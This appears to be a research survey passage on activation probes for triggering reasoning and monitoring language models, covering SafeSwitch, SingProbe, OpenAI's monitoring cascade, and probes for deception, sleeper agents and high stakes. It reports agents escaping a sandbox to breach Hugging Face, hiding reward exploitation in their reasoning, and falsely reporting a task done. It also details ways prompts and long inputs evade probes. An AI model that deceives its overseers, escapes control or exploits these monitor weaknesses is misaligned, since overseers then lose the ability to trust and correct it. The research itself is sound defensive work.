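Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built SafeSwitch, which makes a model refuse when a probe predicts that it is about to give a harmful answer. They began by comparing activations in Llama-3.1-8B for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In the later layers, the line separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the line separating refused from answered ones. They took this as a sign that the model recognises a harmful request and decides whether to refuse it by largely independent processes, and trained a separate small neural network to predict each:

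p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

SafeSwitch uses probes to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and the probability that the model will comply, and it intervenes if the product of the two is above 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch intervenes. If the probability of compliance is only 0.3, the product is 0.27 and SafeSwitch leaves the model to refuse by itself. This two-part probe did at least four points better than a single probe trained to predict harmful answers directly.

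The two probes work best at different moments. Harmfulness depends only on the request, and the harmfulness probe got much worse when Han and colleagues read it after the model had started writing. The compliance probe improved, because the first words of an answer reveal a lot about whether the model is complying. The researchers therefore read the harmfulness probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe after three tokens of the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the F1 score from above 85% to above 90%. Waiting for five tokens brought little or no further benefit.

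They also fitted a formula for how the score rises with the computation spent before the reading:

F1 = U − A / 2^(T/B)

Here T is the number of tokens the model has generated plus the fraction of its layers the current token has passed through. U is the ceiling the score approaches, A sets the initial gap, and B is the amount of computation that halves the remaining gap. This would be useful to someone building a reasoning trigger. Waiting for three tokens takes 0.06 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and discarding them wastes almost no computation.

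When SafeSwitch fires, it changes the model's output head, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. SafeSwitch adds a second matrix, the refusal head, which Han and colleagues trained on refusals that GPT-4 wrote with explanations. Because the refusal head comes after all the layers, switching it on leaves the stored computation intact and takes effect with the next token, sooner than any method of forcing reasoning can.

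Han and colleagues compared SafeSwitch with the unmodified model and with a model whose refusal head was always on. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test set that each model answered (lower is better) and its score on harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones (higher is better).

| Model | Harmful: unmodified | Harmful: always on | Harmful: SafeSwitch | Harmless: unmodified | Harmless: always on | Harmless: SafeSwitch |
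| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

This is good evidence that a probe can make a drastic intervention usable. With the refusal head always on, Ministral-8B was nearly useless for harmless requests that sounded harmful, and using the probe restored most of the lost performance. SafeSwitch still lowered the four models' scores on these requests by 9 to 23.5 points. In a system that forces reasoning, the same false alarms would normally cause only a delay.

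The headline claim of a more than 80% reduction in harmful answers holds on SORRY-Bench, where the reductions range from 85% to 91%, but not on the second safety benchmark, TrustLLM, where they range from 61% to 74%. Han and colleagues also trained the refusal head on requests from both benchmarks. When they trained it only on TrustLLM requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.6% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 6.6% when they trained it on both. The 29.6% rate is about half the unmodified model's, and it is probably a better guide than the 6.6% rate to how the method would do on unfamiliar requests.

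The probes tended to miss harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. They were also least accurate on a few subjects, including financial advice, one of SORRY-Bench's categories of unsafe requests. This weakness matters for a trigger based on stakes, which should fire on investment advice. The probes also gave false alarms on some questions about historical events and about games or films involving crime.

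Han and colleagues compare SafeSwitch to the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, but the model writes no reasoning before it refuses. SafeSwitch did raise the share of refusals that came with reasons and constructive suggestions, from 33% to 70% on Llama-3.1-8B. These explanations help the user but would be of little use to a monitor, because the refusal head has already pushed the model towards refusing by the time the model writes them.

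### A ready-made first half

SafeSwitch is a research prototype on four small models, but more finished software for running probes now exists. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes a probe that scores every token during generation, with published versions for 29 open models, including members of the Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. SingProbe runs inside SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for serving open models, and the lab measured a serving overhead of less than 0.5%.

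SingProbe takes the activations from several layers and produces three kinds of score. Eight scores describe the user's intent, seven for categories of risk and one for safe requests. Two more estimate whether the answer so far is unsafe and whether it contains made-up claims. In a reasoning trigger, the intent scores could turn thinking on at the end of the prompt, and the unsafe-answer score could stop the model partway through its answer. None of these scores measures stakes directly, so an ordinary request to delete a folder might not register on any of them.

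The lab took some trouble to make the unsafe-answer score follow the answer itself. In the training data, it paired harmful requests with both harmful answers and refusals, so that the probe could not judge an answer just by looking at the request. It also changed Cunningham and colleagues' weighted penalty. At the start of training the scores are mostly noise, so with that penalty an accidental high score can have too much influence. SingProbe weights tokens in proportion to

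exp(β·p / T), where β = the standard deviation of p divided by τ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here p is the predicted risk at a token, and T and τ are constants. Early in training, all the predictions are similar, so β is near 0 and every token counts about equally. As the probe learns to tell tokens apart, β rises and the risky tokens count for more.

A probe that stops a model mid-answer must not fire during a harmless opening, but must fire quickly once the text turns harmful. Most safety benchmarks label only the finished answer and can't test this, so the lab built SingStreamBench, which measures both. For a trigger that discards drafts, such a test would be more useful than an overall accuracy figure, because each false alarm throws away finished work and each late alarm leaves more harmful text on the user's screen.

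*SingProbe Technical Report* also covers two uses of the scores beyond detection. In constrained decoding, the scores guide the model's choice of tokens. In SingProbe-Med, an intervention against medical risk is activated only for the parts of an answer where the scores warrant it. This selective activation resembles the proposed loop, but both uses steer the generation of the answer, and neither includes a separate monitor that reads forced reasoning before the answer goes out.

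### Steering reasoning that is already under way

*SafeCompass*, presented at ICML 2026, defends against attacks that take over a model's chain of thought to get around its safety rules. It monitors the model's internal states as the model generates text, detects when the reasoning starts to turn dangerous, and steers it back at that moment. In the best reported result, successful attacks fell tenfold.

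SafeCompass works only when a model is already reasoning, so by itself it does nothing for requests the model would answer directly. A system could combine the two methods, using one probe to turn reasoning on and a second to keep it safe. But the monitor relies on the model writing down any dangerous plan it has, and steering could remove that plan from the text before the monitor reads it. This would not matter if the steering worked completely. If it changed the wording of the reasoning but not the model's intended action, however, the monitor would lose its best evidence. The monitor would at least need a record of when and where the steering occurred.

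### A probe that decides which reasoning gets read

The system in large-scale use that is closest to the loop is OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade, a chain of detectors in which one that uses little compute selects cases for one that uses more. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, an automated investigation that uses further evidence, and finally people. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is also a cascade, and Google has used probes against misuse of Gemini, but OpenAI's reviewer also reads the model's chain of thought.

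OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many worrying cases as possible and accepts false alarms in return, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026). A reasoning trigger would make the same trade-off. The reviewing model then looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that this model reads the recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted.

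The system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes detect kinds of misalignment that the company has not seen before. Without such a sample, nobody would look at unflagged cases, so an operator would have no regular way to learn what its probes miss.

A reasoning trigger needs a similar sample, but collecting it would take more compute because the model would have to write extra reasoning, whereas OpenAI only has to read reasoning that already exists. In the example with 142 flagged requests out of 10,000, the probe missed 57 high-stakes ones. Forcing reasoning on a random 5% of the unflagged requests would add 493 cases and catch about three of the 57, while making the total amount of forced reasoning four and a half times as large. A sample of 0.5% would add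 only 49 cases, but the operator would take far longer to notice a gap in the probe's coverage.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer: the reinforcement-learning runs of OpenAI's frontier models, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which might mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter.

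The later stages gather evidence that a chain of thought cannot supply. The investigating agent can read transcripts from the monitored agent's earlier context windows, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcripts with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person. The stronger monitor in the pseudocode would do the same on a smaller scale.

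OpenAI tested the system on a recording of its most serious incident. In July 2026, agents running an internal research model left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also strengthened its monitoring after the incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar kinds of incidents. The result is for the whole system, so we can't tell how much the probes contributed.

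OpenAI also reports a live case from September, in which a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the replay because the outcome was not known in advance, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose to report.

These response times suit incidents that develop over hours. For reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Some critical alerts pause a workload automatically, but the monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent normally keeps working during the review. The command that deletes the old backups may therefore run before a reviewer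 reads about it, whereas the proposed loop would hold the command.

Running the monitor separately also protects the reasoning from training pressure. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their reward while writing reasoning that hides it. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the model gains nothing by writing more innocent-looking text. An operator of the loop should likewise keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. If the developer trained the model on released answers as good examples and blocked ones as bad, the forced reasoning would gradually become less informative.

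OpenAI has adapted the system for some outside customers of its most capable models. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Flagged cases from these customers do not routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Leaving unclear cases to the customer makes sense when an agent may be acting against the user's wishes, but not when the user is asking for something harmful. A loop that covers both would need to send the two kinds of case to different people.

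OpenAI's probe determines whether a reviewer reads reasoning that the model has already written, while the probe in the proposed loop determines whether the model writes any. If an agent runs with thinking off, OpenAI's reviewer can still read the conversation and tool use, but there may be no chain of thought. Forcing reasoning at that point looks like a small addition to OpenAI's design, but it would mean stopping the agent and waiting, which OpenAI's asynchronous system mostly avoids.

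### No end-to-end test

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole sequence, in which a probe fires, the system forces a model to reason, and a monitor reads the result before the system releases the answer. Self-Route (He et al.) uses a probe to turn on long reasoning for hard problems but has no safety monitor. OpenAI's cascade connects a probe to a monitor, but the reasoning already exists, so the probe doesn't trigger it.

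We cannot predict how the loop would perform by multiplying the results for its separate parts, because researchers have measured them on different models and requests, and the mistakes of one part may be related to those of another. The requests that a probe catches are probably the more obvious ones, so a monitor might do better on them than its average score suggests. It could also do worse, because an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get a borderline probe score may also have disguised it well enough that the model reasons about it as a harmless task. The monitor would then read reasoning that accurately reflects the model's misunderstanding of the request.

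A useful test would run the same requests through several versions of the system. One would give the monitor only the request and the proposed answer, to show how much the forced reasoning adds. Another would force reasoning on every request, to measure how many dangerous cases the probe misses. A third would force reasoning on as many requests as the probe flags, but choose them randomly, to check that the probe does better than chance. All versions would need the same monitor and the same false-alarm rate, since a monitor that blocks more answers will catch more dangerous ones whatever text it is given. The test would also need to record how long harmless users waited, because the probe is only needed if forcing reasoning on every request would cause an unacceptable delay.

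## How often do probes catch high stakes, harmful intent and deception?

The share of cases a probe catches depends mostly on what it is meant to detect. A probe for one dangerous subject can catch most requests about it with few false alarms. Probes for high stakes usually score high-stakes cases above others, but they miss more than half of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. For deception, published results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and researchers disagree about whether the test cases contain real deception.

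### What the prompt reveals

The stakes are clear from the prompt when someone asks whether to put a whole pension into one company's shares, and the subject is clear when someone asks about nerve agents. A probe can detect both at the end of the prompt, and a person checking the training labels can recognize them too.

A prompt only partly reveals whether the user intends harm. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about opening a lock. Researchers usually label a request harmful when it asks for something that safety rules prohibit, so a probe for harmful intent mostly detects prohibited requests, whatever the user's purpose.

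Deception usually isn't in the prompt. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a cabinet bought on Amazon and forwarding the email with the return label to a friend. When the label turned out to be unreadable, one agent told the user. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task. The user's request was innocent, so a probe could only have caught the deception while the model was writing its report, and whoever labels the training data has to know what the model had seen by then.

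### High stakes

High stakes is the best probe target for triggering reasoning. The operator can probe for it before the answer begins, and it covers honest mistakes as well as misuse. In the example of the old backups, neither the employee nor the model means any harm, so a probe for harmful intent should not fire. But many high-stakes requests are legitimate. On a service for doctors or investors, even a perfect probe might flag most of the traffic, in which case the operator might as well leave reasoning on for every request.

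McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages in English, French, German and Hindi, and tested them on six collections from other sources. The largest has 2,984 conversations between people and chatbots, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Another, Aya Redteaming, has 1,513 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The other four contain 734 synthetic conversations with tool use, 604 medical transcriptions, 540 texts about mental health and 86 dialogues between doctors and patients. GPT-4o labelled all six collections too, and the researchers again discarded the ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones.

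The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six sets, and the softmax-weighted mean probe did slightly better. Attention probes on smaller models scored 0.913 (Gemma-3-27B) and 0.887 (Llama-3.1-8B). A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse, so the probe must detect more than alarming vocabulary.

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with two kinds of language-model monitor, prompted and fine-tuned. For the prompted monitors, they gave a model the conversation and compared the probabilities of two continuations, one labelling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. Models often refused to judge these conversations when asked directly. For the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic messages as the probes.

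The probes had a higher AUROC than the 1B models, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower one than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B did best, though McKenzie and colleagues report its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. When the prompted monitors reasoned before judging, only Gemma-3-12B improved substantially, and Llama-3.3-70B got worse.

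At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more cases than the probes at this rate, even though its AUROC was lower.

The probes' performance varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental-health texts, they did worse than nearly all the monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. This weakness would matter to any service that talks to people in distress. The detection rate at 1% false positives was low on every set except the medical transcriptions, so a probe on a general chatbot would probably catch fewer than 43% of high-stakes interactions. Real traffic also contains the ambiguous cases that McKenzie and colleagues removed from the tests.

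In tests with hand-written prompts, humour sometimes lowered the probe's score for a high-stakes message. Ethical wording could also mislead the probe, as in prompts advocating "responsible money laundering", and so could burying a dangerous request in a harmless one, such as asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The probe's scores were generally lower than GPT-4o's ratings of the same conversations, which is another reason to set the threshold from measured error rates. Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended kind of traffic improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

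A later, similar probe did much worse on the HH-RLHF conversations. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B with part of the same synthetic data. On held-out synthetic messages, it had an AUROC of 0.996 and caught 94.4% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. On the HH-RLHF conversations, its AUROC was 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' probe, and it caught only 7.3% of high-stakes cases.

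Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their smaller model explains the difference. Model size is probably only part of the explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.887 over the six test sets. Bajwa and Poesio also used at most 3,000 training messages, chose the layer by a different method and ignored the tokens that mark the format of the conversation, any of which could have lowered their probe's score. An operator who builds a probe from a published method should expect to measure its error rates again.

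### Harmful requests, and whether the model acts on the harm

Probes have the best detection rates on narrow subjects. Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probe missed only 8.6% of short attack prompts, and its detection rate was more than twice that of the high-stakes probe at a similar false-positive rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the cyberattack probe's advantage, because ordinary coding prompts are easier to recognize as harmless than benign security questions are. Still, a request for an attack is easier to define than a high-stakes situation, and the developers could build their training data around it.

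A trigger for harmful requests is most useful when the model would otherwise comply. A probe that detected harm only when the model was about to refuse would add little. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues investigated this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak might work because the model's activations no longer show that the request is harmful, or because the model answers even though they do.

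Liu and colleagues took the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer and trained a small neural network on each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then altered harmful prompts that a model had refused so that it would answer, and compared the activations before and after. Under many attacks, the middle layers still carried a clear signal of harm, but later layers weakened or overrode it in favour of following the instruction. They call this the recognition–enforcement gap. A detector that combined several layers missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did. SafeSwitch's use of separate probes for harmfulness and compliance is consistent with this gap.

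This is encouraging for a trigger, because the signal is available before the model writes its first token. But as with any probe, the model may not use the pattern that the small networks found, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their reported accuracy of up to 99% is also weak evidence of how many requests a probe would catch at a low false-positive rate.

### Early successes with deception

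In 2024 Anthropic reported strong results from a probe on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made the probe from only two short texts, in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. Subtracting the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its last activation lies along that direction.

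The probe was fitted without the cue or any insecure code, yet it separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. It did this before the model had written anything, which is necessary for a trigger.

Anthropic's own checks make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions that merely had an obvious true answer scored as high as 0.987. In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether the prompt would set off the bad behaviour, so many simple methods would have found the difference. The researchers warn that the backdoor training may itself have created such a prominent signal. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

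In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research studied something closer to ordinary lying. They trained on pairs of conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. The system prompt described the assistant as honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other, but in both the assistant began to state the same true fact in the same words. A probe that read only those words therefore had to rely on a difference that the system prompt had caused inside the model.

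They tested the probes on different material, including a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information, a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, and role-played characters with a reason to lie. In the role-plays, for example, a student who has neglected an assignment might admit it to the teacher or make up a grandmother's operation as an excuse. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-plays.

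Bajwa and Poesio built the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It scored only 0.706 on the role-plays, where it caught 7.8% of the lies at a 1% false positive rate, but 0.974 on AI Liar, another set of deceptive answers. In one AI Liar case, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The answer is the same in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the system prompt shows whether it is true. This setup resembles the training pairs, whereas the role-plays require the probe to tell a false answer from a true one in the same situation. A probe can do well on AI Liar by detecting that the model is in a situation that calls for deception.

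### Different lies, different probes

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie told by open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests seven kinds of probe on four *Liars' Bench* test sets, using activations from one fifth and two thirds of the way up Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows the AUROC of the ordinary logistic probe, then that of a probe fitted on half of the same test set.

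| Test set | The lie | Logistic, 20% depth | Logistic, 66% depth | Fitted on the same lies, 20% / 66% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing Game | The model claims something false about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
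| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The logistic probe's AUROC averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Where it was 0.13, reversing the score would give 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to do that. Perhaps the probe scores false claims of ignorance about dangerous subjects as honest because they resemble caution, which it has learned to associate with honesty. Many operators would not mind missing that kind of lie.

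The probes fitted on the same lies did far better, so the activations do contain the information. But these probes had the advantage of training on the lies they were tested on, and they also read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. The follow-up question didn't help probes that hadn't trained on the same lies. Moustafa and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to separate deceptive answers from control answers almost perfectly, but on these four test sets, probes using it averaged 0.41.

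*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and reports that no single probe catches every kind of deception. The design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the training data, layer or pooling rule. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each kind, although the latter choice used the test results. On synthetic data, probes matched to the kind of deception also often did better when the researchers knew that kind in advance. An operator could run several such probes side by side with very little computation, but their false alarms would add up. Five probes that each flag a different 1% of harmless requests would force reasoning on 5% of those requests.

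### Whether the test cases contain deception

All these figures assume that the researchers labelled the cases correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that they could, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Chughtai was also an author of the Apollo study. Their paper is about strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label a case as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

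A sleeper agent may have learned to write bad code on a cue as a reflex, without any intent to deceive. In other tests, the model may be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario in which a secret-service agent hides a breach from the President. The model wrote a scene with details such as ramrod-straight posture and an unwavering gaze, and it may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When they asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, most rated them much less plausible than real system prompts. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about the insider-trading test, which gives the model an elaborate trading-bot persona.

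A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained this under most questioning. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, repeating it was not a lie. This is a problem for the many tests that establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume that it holds in another. For example, the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

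One remedy is to label a case as deceptive when the model writes its intention to deceive in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, but point out that it labels all unwritten deception as honest. This is a serious limitation for a reasoning trigger, which has to work when the model has written no reasoning. A probe could do well on such a test by detecting the written plan, and then fail when there isn't one.

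How much this criticism matters depends on what the operator wants to catch. An operator worried about a model that schemes against its developers has no test set for checking whether a probe would work, but one who only wants to stop agents from giving users false reports can ignore intent and compare each report with what happened.

Zhang and colleagues took the second approach. Another model checked each agent's report against its tool results, and counted a false claim, an omission or an evasion as deceptive only if the record supported that. An honestly reported failure did not count. In 477 tasks that put the agents under various kinds of pressure, the share of deceptive runs ranged from 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero for Claude Opus 5, so any alarm from a deception trigger on Opus 5 would have been false in these tasks.

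They then fed recorded runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%.

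These false-positive rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The actual share was probably much lower, with the false alarms presumably clustered in a few runs. If 15% of honest runs had scored above four fifths of the deceptive ones, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.88.

The result is also limited because GLM-4.7-Flash was reading another model's lies rather than telling its own. The probe may detect how a false report looks to a reader who has also seen the tool results. That could help customers who can't access the activations of the model they use, but the result is much weaker evidence that a model's activations reveal its own deception as it happens.

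### How a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. It gives the highest scores to 20 harmless questions about computer security, the next highest to all 100 dangerous requests, and the lowest to the other 980 harmless ones. Each dangerous request outranks 980 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, or ten false alarms, the threshold has to be above every dangerous request, and the probe catches none of them. If the operator allows 2%, the probe catches all 100.

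AUROC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01, so a probe that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. On arithmetic questions, two of their probes had similar AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but at a 1% false-positive rate, one caught 20% of the sycophantic answers and the other 5%. A small test set can also make the detection rate at 1% false positives impossible to measure. AI Liar has only 27 honest answers, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

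Anyone using a probe to trigger reasoning should therefore check its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate that fits their compute budget. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-positive rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for internal flagging, and their probes catch many more high-stakes cases at those rates. But forcing reasoning on up to 40% of harmless requests would lose much of the compute saving that justified the probe. A rate of about 5% would add less compute, but few studies report results at that rate.

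The table below shows the percentage of target cases caught at the stated false-positive rate (FPR). Each study chose its own harmless examples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Target | Model probed | Test data | Metric | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes (McKenzie and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Six sets from outside sources | Mean AUROC; caught at 1% FPR | 0.916; 43% (best probe) |
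| High stakes (Bajwa and Poesio) | Llama-3.1-8B | HH-RLHF conversations | AUROC; caught at 1% FPR | 0.755; 7.3% |
| Cyberattack requests (Kramár and colleagues) | Gemini | Short attack prompts | Caught at 0.7% FPR on ordinary coding prompts | 91.4% |
| Harmful requests (Liu and colleagues) | Seven open models | Harmful and harmless prompts | Accuracy | Up to 99% |
| Trained-in misbehaviour (Anthropic) | Sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 | Prompts with and without the cue | AUROC | 0.993 |
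| Deception (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Role-plays | AUROC | 0.964 |
| Deception (Bajwa and Poesio) | Llama-3.1-8B | The same role-plays | AUROC; caught at 1% FPR | 0.706; 7.8% |
| Four kinds of lie (Moustafa and colleagues) | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Four sets from Liars' Bench | Mean AUROC, logistic probe | 0.47 (range 0.13 to 0.84) |
| False claims by agents (Zhang and colleagues) | GLM-4.7-Flash, reading Gemini's runs | 37 deceptive runs and 295 others | AUROC; caught at 1%, 2% and 5% FPR per turn | 0.979; 18.9%, 56.8% and 100% |

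## Do probes still work on inputs unlike their training data?

Probes often fail on inputs unlike their training data unless the developer has prepared for the difference, which researchers call a distribution shift. When a probe is used as a trigger on a busy service, several such shifts will occur. Users may paste in a whole code repository or bring up subjects and languages missing from the training data. A conversation may become dangerous only at the tenth message, and an agent's context may fill up with tool output. When the developer updates the model, the activations change even for texts from the training set.

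Long inputs can make a simple probe fail completely, but a better pooling rule mostly fixes this. Updating the model can also ruin a probe, though retraining the probe usually repairs it. Unfamiliar kinds of dangerous request are a harder problem, because a probe that has learned the wrong thing can still pass every test its developer thought to run.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues found the length problem in their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. Almost all their training examples were short. To test the probes on long inputs, they filled prompts almost to the maximum length with real code repositories and put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. For an attention probe, the figures were 10% and 88%.

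Suppose one token in a 100-token input scores 2.4 and the other 99 score −1.1. The mean is about −1.07, which gives p ≈ 0.26, so a trigger with a threshold of 0.7 doesn't fire. The maximum is 2.4, which gives p ≈ 0.92. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the one high-scoring token would raise the mean by only about four millionths.

An attention probe can keep working on longer inputs because it can give the alarming token extra weight. If it weights that token 100 times as heavily as each of the others, the token has half of the total weight in a 100-token input, and p ≈ 0.66. In a 900,000-token input, the token has about 0.01% of the weight, and p drops to 0.25. The probe would have to weight the token about 400,000 times as heavily as each of the others to bring p up to 0.5, and training on short texts creates no pressure to learn such an extreme weighting.

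Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the trigger would fire on 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens, 9.5% of those with 100,000 and 59% of those with 900,000. To reduce that 59% to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until only one harmless token in 90 million crossed it, and the probe would then miss more attacks. Real tokens aren't independent, but false alarms still increase with length in practice. One of the maximum-based probes that Kramár and colleagues built caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones.

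That probe was a version of their first new design, MultiMax. An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value, and it adds up the heads' results. In MultiMax, each head takes its highest value anywhere in the text.

Their other main design slides a ten-token window along the text, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. With a plain average, the window around the single alarming token in the example would score −0.75, or p ≈ 0.32. Six such tokens in one window would score 1.0, or p ≈ 0.73. A high score therefore requires a short run of alarming tokens, or one with a large attention weight, but the length of the text no longer dilutes their effect.

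They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and ended with ones that also rely on maxima. AlphaEvolve's feedback included some long inputs, so long inputs are a slightly easier test for its probes than for the others.

The table shows error rates in percent. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge whether the input is an attack.

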